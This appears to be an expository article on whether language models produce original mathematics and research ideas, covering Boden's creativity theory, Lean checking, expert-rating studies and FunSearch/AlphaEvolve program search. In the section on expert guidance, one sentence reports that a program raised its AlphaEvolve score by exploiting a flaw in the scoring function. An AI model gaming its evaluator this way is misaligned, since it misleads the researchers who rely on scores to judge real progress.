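# Originality in language models and the role of expert guidance in AI-assisted mathematics

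## What counts as an original idea and what an expert contributes

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Mathematicians use them to search for proofs, and some of those proofs have answered questions that had been open for decades. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aletheia, a system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, solved without human help a problem that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in 1980. People disagree about how original such results are, that is, whether the models produce new ideas or mainly rework ideas that people had already written down. They also disagree about the role of expert guidance, which is whatever a specialist adds to a model's work, such as the problem, an approach, corrections, checking or an explanation.

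If a mathematician gives a model a conjecture and the model outputs a correct proof that nobody had written before, it is still unclear whether the idea was new and whose it was. The proof may rest on a trick that specialists in a neighbouring subject have used for fifty years. The mathematician may have named that trick in the prompt. Or the model may have produced forty wrong proofs first, and the mathematician had to recognise that the forty-first was correct.

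### New to whom

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) pointed out that a novel idea can be new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier, or new in history. In AI-assisted mathematics, an idea is new to the system if the program produced it without getting it from its training text, its prompt or a search. It is new to the field if nobody had found it before.

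Boden treats historical novelty as a special case of personal novelty, since whoever has an idea first in history also has it for the first time personally. When a person and a model work together, an idea can be new to the field without having originated with the model. For example, an expert might type an unpublished idea into the prompt, and the model might build a proof on it. A literature search can show that an idea is old, but if the idea is new, the search can't show whether the expert or the model came up with it.

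Novelty alone is easy to achieve. Anyone can multiply two random fifty-digit numbers and get a true equation that nobody has ever written, and no journal would publish it. Requiring that an idea also be valuable excludes such cases. But people judge value by social standards, so, as Boden accepts, identifying creative ideas is never a purely scientific matter.

*Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the two kinds of novelty separately. The researchers took competition problems from a website where competitors post their solutions, showed a model some of the solutions to each problem, and asked for a different one. An answer that differed from the solutions shown could still match one they had held back, so they counted it as unknown only if it differed from all of them. The scores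 matter little now, because the models date from 2024 and three language models did the judging. "Unknown" meant only that the solution was absent from one website, and any judgment that a proof is new to the field is likewise only as reliable as the search behind it.

Boden also sorted creative ideas by how people reach them. In combining, people join familiar ideas that nobody had joined before. In exploring, they work within a fixed style or set of rules and find out what the rules permit. In transforming, they change one of the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Boden's examples come from art, chemistry and physics, but there are clear examples in mathematics too.

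Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example of combining. It uses topology, the study of "open" and "closed" sets, which seems to have nothing to do with primes. Furstenberg called a set of whole numbers open if it is empty or made up of arithmetic progressions that run on forever in both directions, like …, −4, 1, 6, 11, …. A set is closed if the numbers outside it form an open set. Each such progression is also closed, because the numbers outside it make up the other progressions with the same step. If there were only finitely many primes, their multiples would form a finite union of closed sets, which is closed. The numbers left over, 1 and −1, would then form an open set. But a set of two numbers cannot contain an endless progression, so there are infinitely many primes.

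Carl Friedrich Gauss was exploring in 1796 when he showed that a regular polygon with 17 sides can be drawn using only a straightedge and compass. The rules for such constructions were two thousand years old and had always allowed it. A generation later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky transformed geometry by dropping Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it. In their geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

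Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. One result can also belong to several kinds. Gauss, for example, explored Euclid's constructions with algebra that Euclid did not have.

Three narrower terms help describe AI-assisted work. Recombination means joining known ideas or methods in a way that nobody had tried. Iterative refinement, a form of exploring, means improving a candidate through repeated small changes, testing each one and then keeping or dropping it. New theory means concepts or structures that go beyond solving one problem and change which questions and methods are available. Whether models have produced any new theory became openly disputed in 2026.

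Boden's work gives a reason not to dismiss recombination, as critics often do. Of the three kinds of creativity, Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest for a computer. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but in 2009 it lacked the knowledge to pick out the few pairs worth keeping. Boden remarks in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that creative combination is unlike shaking marbles in a bag, because the ideas must have an intelligible link. Language models have absorbed far more written associations than any program Boden could discuss, so this obstacle now looks much smaller.

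### How a language model arrives at a proof

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text. The resulting model approximates how language continues in a given context, including contexts that never occurred in training. It is not a table of stored sentences, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

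To produce text, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and computes a new distribution. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it draw unlikely tokens more often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible passages of a thousand tokens, while a large training collection holds perhaps tens of trillions of tokens. Nearly every page a model outputs, including nonsense, is therefore new as a string.

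Later training changes what the model's probabilities reflect. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, developers pose problems for which a program can recognise success (a correct number, code that passes its tests, a proof that a checker accepts). The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the developers' software adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable. What the model is likely to write then depends partly on what has worked, as well as on what people have written. However, each attempt provides little information for training. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, noted that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them. Even a long proof earns only one reward or punishment, which helps explain why developers begin by training on text.

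Current models also reason at length in writing before they answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so an early calculation can change what the model is likely to write much later. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models gain information from their own output this way. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that models score higher when they use more computation per answer, including on PhD-level exercises.

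A further step is to divide the work among subagents, copies of the model that each receive part of a task from another copy. One may attempt a lemma while another looks for errors in it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes such a system for mathematical research, in which a program coordinates the agents. When they get stuck, the system writes a readable report, a mathematician identifies the bottleneck and tells the agents how to proceed, and they resume the search from there. If this produces a proof, crediting it to the model alone or the mathematician alone would be a poor description of how it was found.

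### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a language in which people or programs write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, which new proofs can use. If Lean's small core checking program accepts a proof that has no gaps and no extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof's author is unreliable.

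Lean users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry". The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that no "sorry" remained in seven theorems that a system called LeanMarathon translated into Lean. Such translations can be long. *LeanMarathon*, the paper on that system, mentions that another program wrote roughly 4,000 lines for a proof about a different Erdős problem.

The check applies to the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can turn a hard conjecture into an easy or false one. So someone who knows the subject has to read the final statement and any new definitions it depends on, even if nobody reads the 4,000 lines in between.

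A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is original. Lean would accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, just as it would accept a new proof. To find out whether a result is new, people search the literature and ask specialists. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a research team that had a model do the first round of verification and searching, then had experts judge correctness and novelty. A proof can also pass every check without helping mathematicians understand why the theorem holds. Turning a correct proof into one that people understand, teach and reuse is separate work, known as digestion.

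### Arguments that a model cannot be original

The oldest argument is from 1843, when Ada Lovelace added notes to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. The passage, which Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reprints, is less dismissive than its reputation suggests, because Lovelace also expected that arranging mathematics for the engine would throw new light on parts of the subject.

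Turing considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new", and asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He preferred the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise, because it can be tested, and machines often surprised him. He suspected that the objection rested on a fallacy to which mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind which has a fact also has, at once, everything that follows from it. The point is strong for mathematics because every theorem already follows from its axioms, so no proof could be original if working out consequences never was.

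Whether evidence can settle the matter depends on what the objector is claiming. The prediction that machines will output only what their programmers foresaw is a factual claim, and a proof that surprises the programmers refutes it. But no output could refute the view that whatever a machine produces belongs to the people who built it, because that view is a rule about credit. Boden draws the distinction by saying that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, which is far more than anyone has told it to do.

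A modern objection related to Lovelace's is that models only interpolate, or fill in between the examples they were trained on. Interpolation is usually defined using the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the examples. The convex hull of three points on a sheet of paper, for example, is the triangle with those points as its corners. Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

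The objection looks weak at first under this definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points do lie inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, the internal description from which it computes its answer. But the same paper found that closeness to the training data was more closely related to accuracy than being inside the hull was. The geometric question therefore has an answer once we choose a space and a definition, but that answer reveals little about originality. For example, Furstenberg's proof was new even though it lies "between" topology and number theory in some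 sense.

The best-known objection today is that language models are "stochastic parrots". In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training text contains only forms, so the model has no access to meaning and readers supply any meaning they find in its output.

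Later sceptics extended this to reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model that names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon is giving the most common continuation of the sentence, and that a model that reasons step by step is imitating how people set out their steps. The first claim fits questions whose answers appear many times in the training text, but an unproved conjecture has no such common continuation. The second claim is harder to dismiss, since a model could well find a new proof by imitating the patterns of old ones, but it is then unclear how calling this imitation detracts from the result.

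The "stochastic parrot" slogan covers several claims, and some could be true while others are false, as the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* also maintains. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender told students in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Success rates on new problems can refute that claim. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) identifies another testable claim, that token co-occurrence and surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does, and reports evidence against it from tasks that resemble invented languages. Theorems cannot settle the further claim that models mean nothing by what they write, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever its producer meant by it. For the same reason, that claim has little bearing on whether the theorems are new.

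Defenders of the models often reply that people recombine too. Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, grants that models are bounded by their training data but adds that humans are as well, since nobody has an idea wholly separate from everything they have read or experienced. (The essay's remark that models had no interesting mathematics to show is out of date.) Bender told WHYY in *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse each other's phrases and ideas, but they do it because the ideas are meaningful to them and because they intend to communicate. Both can be right, because the defenders' reply shows that recombining does not rule out originality, while Bender's answer concerns what recombining is like for the one who does it.

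The remaining reply is that a model rarely works alone. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is above 99 percent. An automatic checker, such as Lean, then identifies any successful attempts. A system built this way can reach results that the model on its own almost never outputs.

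Goedecke is uneasy about giving the model credit for this, because a random number generator connected to a test for primes will also "find" new primes all day, and nobody would call it clever. The comparison is fair, but blind guessing works there because primes are common. Among hundred-digit numbers, roughly one in 230 is prime. Random strings of symbols are almost never proofs, so no feasible number of random attempts would find one. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries where chance would never succeed, then the model itself has already done most of the searching. This can be tested if developers publish how many attempts they made.

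### Five questions about who did what

Even when everyone agrees that a result is new to the field, the question of who contributed what remains. That question predates language models. BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. As Boden recounts, critics objected that the programmers had spoon-fed it the relevant questions. The programmers had set it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas the historical scientists' real breakthrough was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

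In mathematics the division of labour can be finer. For any AI-assisted result one can ask:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who supplied the approach, the general method of attack?
3. Who found the decisive step, the idea without which the rest of the proof would not work?
4. Who checked the result?
5. Who explained it?

Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy instead. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has five levels of AI involvement in research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six, the highest being for a system that identifies important problems and creates new concepts without human intervention. Scales are useful for comparing systems, but a single level cannot show that a person chose the method while a program found the key idea. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also recommends that researchers report autonomy separately from scientific significance,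 which seems right because a program can prove something trivial without any help.

The first and fourth questions cover more work than they appear to. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs against an automatic score. The mathematicians usually started with a clear objective but could not fully specify it, and they worked out what to ask for by running experiments and revising them. Checking the results also took expertise. Earlier trials inside the company had shown that a program could raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring function, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data, and someone had to notice that the improvement was meaningless.

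An invented example, in which a well-known puzzle is still open, shows how far the answers can vary. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from an 8 × 8 board. Colouring the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, leads to a proof that they cannot. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 black and 31 white squares. But opposite corners share a colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The colouring is the decisive step, because colours are not part of the puzzle and the rest of the proof is counting.

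Now imagine three histories, each of which ends in exactly this proof.

| | Batch run | Conversation | Dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Specialists, who had compiled a list of 500 open puzzles | The mathematician | The mathematician |
| Approach | The model | The mathematician, who told it to stop listing cases and look for something that every domino keeps in balance | The mathematician |
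| Decisive step | The model | The model, which proposed two colours | The mathematician, who wrote "colour it like a chessboard" |
| Checking | Lean, after a specialist had compared the Lean statement with the puzzle | The mathematician | A subagent, then the mathematician |
| Explanation | A student, a month later | The model, in a draft that the mathematician rewrote | The model |

A reader needs the prompts and the failed attempts, as well as the proof, to tell which history produced it. Even in the batch run, the proof's originality is debatable, because the model's training text may have contained colouring arguments for other boards. The proof would then recombine existing arguments, but it would still be new to the field.

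The conversation is hard to classify. "Look for something that every domino keeps in balance" nearly gives the colouring away to an experienced problem-solver, who might say the mathematician found the decisive step. A beginner would see a vague hint and a clever response. Researchers could make some progress on this question by giving the model the puzzle several hundred times without the hint and as many times with it. If the model finds the colouring once in 200 attempts without the hint and half the time with it, the hint accounts for most of its success. If it succeeds about half the time either way, the hint made little difference.

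## Research ideas written by models and judged by experts

One way to measure originality is to have specialists rate research proposals without telling them which ones a model wrote. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did this with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are dated, but later work still builds on the design.

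### Blind ratings before and after the work

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers through professional chat groups, social media and a conference. Each researcher wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Si and colleagues paid $300 per proposal and promised a $1,000 bonus for the five best.

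To generate the model's proposals, a program looked up related papers, had Claude write 4,000 short ideas per topic, deleted near-duplicates and ran a tournament in which Claude judged the remaining proposals in pairs. One set of 49 was Claude's top choices, and Si picked another 49 from the same pool by hand. A model then rewrote all the proposals, including the human ones, in a single style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human proposals from the model's did no better than chance.

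Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. Average novelty was 4.84 for the human proposals, 5.64 for Claude's top choices and 5.81 for those Si picked. The model still led on novelty when the team counted each proposal once, or each reviewer once, instead of each review. The model scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

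The overall scores give a rough idea of what expert selection adds. Human proposals averaged 4.68, the ideas Claude chose averaged 4.85, and the ideas Si chose, none of which Si had written, averaged 5.34. Si's choices therefore scored 0.49 higher than Claude's, while Claude's scored only 0.17 higher than the human proposals.

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submissions around the top 43 percent of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When the team used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals, the other half agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same measure gave 66 percent in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

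In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out the proposals. Forty-three people each finished a randomly assigned project, 19 working from human proposals and 24 from Claude's. They spent an average of 103 hours and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

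| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Claude's ideas, before | Claude's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for Claude's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended with slightly higher scores, but none of those final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The model's lead therefore disappeared, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were better.

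Much of the drop seems to have occurred because reviewers of a plan often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project saw weak results and missing comparisons. Claude had also proposed studies that were too expensive. In six projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods hadn't changed. The passage of time doesn't seem to account for it, since the human proposals should have become less novel too, and their score barely moved. Impressive plans seem to have made reviewers rate the methods as more novel, which is a reason to doubt novelty scores for plans in general.

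### Proposals that followed existing papers

Reviewers can also rate an idea as novel because they do not know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that model-written documents had copied something and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si's program, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. For the new proposals, each expert named a topic they knew well and examined three proposals on it.

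The experts scored similarity from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers whose papers were the suspected sources and adjusted the scores based on their replies. After this check, seven documents had a 5 and five had a 4, together 24 percent of the total. The figure rises to 36 percent if it includes claims that remained unconfirmed because the source's authors could not be reached.

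One of the 5s went to "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si's team had showcased. The blind reviewers had not noticed that its method matched one in a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a model is. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph".

The 24 percent includes proposals that scored 4. That score can describe recombination, which may be new to the field even when the credit is missing, so the 14 percent that scored 5 are the clearer failures. The experts were told to expect copying, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Nobody searched human proposals equally hard, so the study cannot show that models copy more than people do. It does show that experts rating novelty can miss close copies that experts looking for copying will find.

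Automatic detectors missed such copies mainly because they could not find the source. To test them, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write disguised versions of 480 papers. Given a disguised version and its source side by side, Claude and GPT-4o each recognised the copy about 89 percent of the time. When they first had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. Neither Turnitin, a commercial service, nor OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught any copies in a sample of 36. Searches rely on some resemblance between the query and the source, and the disguised versions used different vocabulary. Mathematicians face a similar difficulty when a lemma is known in another subject under another name.

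### How much a model's ideas vary

Of the 4,000 ideas that Claude wrote on each topic in the 2024 experiment, only about 200 were not near-duplicates, although the prompt listed earlier titles and told Claude to avoid repeating them. The program measured duplication with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

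cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program treated an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used the same measure on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

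Whether these numbers are high depends on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas. Some repetition remained, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In their own sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. But people often use that metaphor too, so a fair test needs human answers to the same requests.

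*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 390 requests in 13 languages and 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The last two figures are the fairest to compare, since nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap within a model. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more similar to each other than models' answers were.

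Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and worked out which four to eight earlier works lay behind each. They then had nine models propose an idea from the same works. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas by type. The need to connect separate lines of work was the starting point for 12.1 percent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models'. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main method in 5.1 percent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the models'. The human authors more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Letting two of the models reason at length before answering increased the share of combinations.

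The complaint that models mainly recombine existing ideas is partly true, at least when someone gives them a few abstracts and asks for an idea. But that prompt encourages combination, and the human authors could also draw on conversations and failed experiments.

Users can recover some variety by combining models or changing the prompt. According to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), 100 product ideas drawn equally from four models were almost as varied as 100 human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts such as an instruction to write as a poet who avoids clichés spread the answers out but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

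Repeated attempts achieve less when a model usually tries the same few approaches. If a problem needs a different one, the chance of success per attempt may be so small that thousands of attempts repeat the same failures. An expert who suggests a new approach can then help more than another thousand attempts.

### A controlled test of novelty and usefulness

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, avoided human judges by building an artificial task for the first of Boden's kinds of creativity, combining familiar ideas. The task uses a network in which points stand for concepts and links stand for relations between them, with each link labelled by a letter. The researchers trained small language models on the individual links, then gave them two points and asked for a path between them that used certain labels and avoided others. Many paths can be correct.

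A path P with h links has novelty

N(P) = a·h + b·S(P)

where S(P) is the average of −log w over the path's labels and w is how common each label is. Long paths and rare labels therefore count as novel. Usefulness is zero if the path breaks any condition. Otherwise it is

U(P) = (1 + c·r)(1 + d·f)

where r is the number of required labels and f the number of forbidden ones. The researchers choose the constants a, b, c and d, and a model's creativity score is the average of U × N over many requests.

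For example, if all four constants are 1 and logarithms are to base 2, a path of three links whose labels have frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has S = (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so its novelty is 5. If it meets a request that requires one label and forbids another, its usefulness is 2 × 2 = 4 and its score is 20. A path that uses the forbidden label scores 0, however unusual it is.

The models' paths became less novel as the number of conditions increased. This trade-off appeared in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, and greater size did not appear to remove it. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that it may explain why Claude's proposals did badly once people carried them out. A required label is a simple stand-in for a proper comparison with earlier methods, and a forbidden label is a stand-in for an experiment that nobody can afford.

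That is a large extrapolation from models with at most 100 million weights, since the leading ones have many billions. A path also counts as novel in the task if it is long and unusual, whether or not anyone has found it before. Because no people attempted the task, and extra conditions narrow the choices for any solver, the results cannot show that the trade-off is unique to language models.

### Newer models and models trained on old text

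*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) nearly repeated the first Si experiment with newer models. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them model proposals and half human-written papers published in 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was about 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success, which agrees with the 2025 finding that the models' plans read better than they work. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outscored the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but not on expected success.

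This comparison was harder for the models than the 2024 one, because published papers have already passed through a long selection process. The reviewers also guessed that 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the papers were AI-generated, so they were less blind to the source than the design intended. The six models did not include the strongest from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the scores do not show what the best current models can do.

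Zhong and colleagues also compared more than 90,000 proposals, written from literature with a 2025 cutoff, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas 18 percent as often as the papers matched each other. They matched the papers' problems far more often than their approaches. Matching can't identify the most original proposals, since those would match nothing, but reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often than the others, so few of them were likely to be overlooked breakthroughs.

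Two of the six models predated 2026 and could not have seen the papers. Researchers could use a much earlier cutoff by training a model only on text from before some date and asking it for a later discovery. The training text could not contain the answer, and researchers would already know that the answer was valuable.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, which imitates the period's style well but is not very coherent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents models trained on historical text and uses 2,344 dated events to test whether later knowledge has leaked in. A test of discovery would be harder to interpret than these tests of style and leakage. If a model trained on text up to 1913 describes an event of 1920, later text has leaked into its training data. If it describes general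 relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the cause could be leakage or discovery. Testing the model on later events that nobody could have deduced would help distinguish the two.

The person who writes the prompt can also leak the answer. Asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time gives away the decisive step, while asking for something new about physics gives almost no direction. An experimenter who already knows the answer will find it hard to write a question that a physicist of 1913 might have asked.

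*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries need more than generalising from data and deducing from rules. Its example is Max Planck's proposal that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, E = hν, which had no place in classical mechanics. If a model trained only on earlier physics proposed this without a hint, that would be strong evidence that training on existing text does not rule out such discoveries. A failure would be weaker evidence, because by modern standards little text survives from before 1900, and a model trained on it might be too weak to do ordinary physics.

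### What ratings leave open and proofs can settle

Expert ratings show whether a proposal seems new and promising to informed readers, which helps someone decide what to try next. They cannot establish that nobody had the idea before or that it will work. Ratings by models are less reliable still. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that models consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which covers 1,381 expert-judged ideas, models gave reasons much like the experts' but quite different scores.

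Mathematics is a firmer test because correctness does not depend on how promising an idea sounds. When a model works on an open problem, people have fixed the question in advance and can recognise an answer. A valid proof also separates discoveries from plausible falsehoods, which the model's estimate of plausibility may not do. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats discoveries as statements absent from the training data. It finds that even restricting a model to a small frontier of conjectures does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations (false statements produced by the model).

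Experts still have to search the literature, with all the difficulties that Gupta and Pruthi found, though mathematicians can reduce these difficulties by testing models on questions whose answers they have not published. Experts also have to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, and they may disagree about that as much as the reviewers of proposals did.

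## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs against a fixed score

Some open problems require finding an object, such as the largest set of points that obeys a certain rule, instead of a proof. A short program can check whether a proposed object obeys the rule and measure how large it is. Google DeepMind built two systems for such problems, FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. In both, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and an evaluator automatically scores each version.

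### The loop

A person first writes the evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found that FunSearch did better when they also wrote a fixed skeleton for the program and let the model rewrite only the part that makes the important choices. The system then repeats the same few steps:

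```
database = [starting program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    examples = pick good and varied programs from database
    prompt   = task description + examples
    child    = program the model writes in reply to prompt
    score    = evaluator(child)
    if child runs and its output is valid:
        add child and its score to database
return the best program in database
```

Each FunSearch prompt shows two earlier programs, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third for the model to complete. To keep the programs varied, FunSearch divides the database into separate populations called islands. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Without these resets, a run can get stuck on programs that no small change improves.

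Within an island, programs with identical scores form a cluster. The software picks cluster i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a temperature, which plays the same role here as in drawing tokens. If two clusters score 10 and 8, the software picks the better one 73 percent of the time at T = 2 and 88 percent of the time at T = 1.

FunSearch drew about a million samples from Codey, a fairly small code-writing model that was not trained on the problems FunSearch tackled. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded Codey as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples because it uses stronger models and gives them more context. It can also rewrite whole files instead of one short function.

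The method works best when the score measures how much better one candidate is than another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside its scope because a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof without measuring how close a failed proof is to being correct.

### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. If we treat the lists as points in n dimensions, no three points of a cap set lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

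In dimension 2 there are nine points. Consider (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The four ways to choose three of them give the sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). None is (0,0), so the four points form a cap set. Any fifth point would complete a line with two of them. For example, (2,2) completes a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and (0,2) completes one with (0,0) and (0,1). Four is the maximum size of a cap set in dimension 2.

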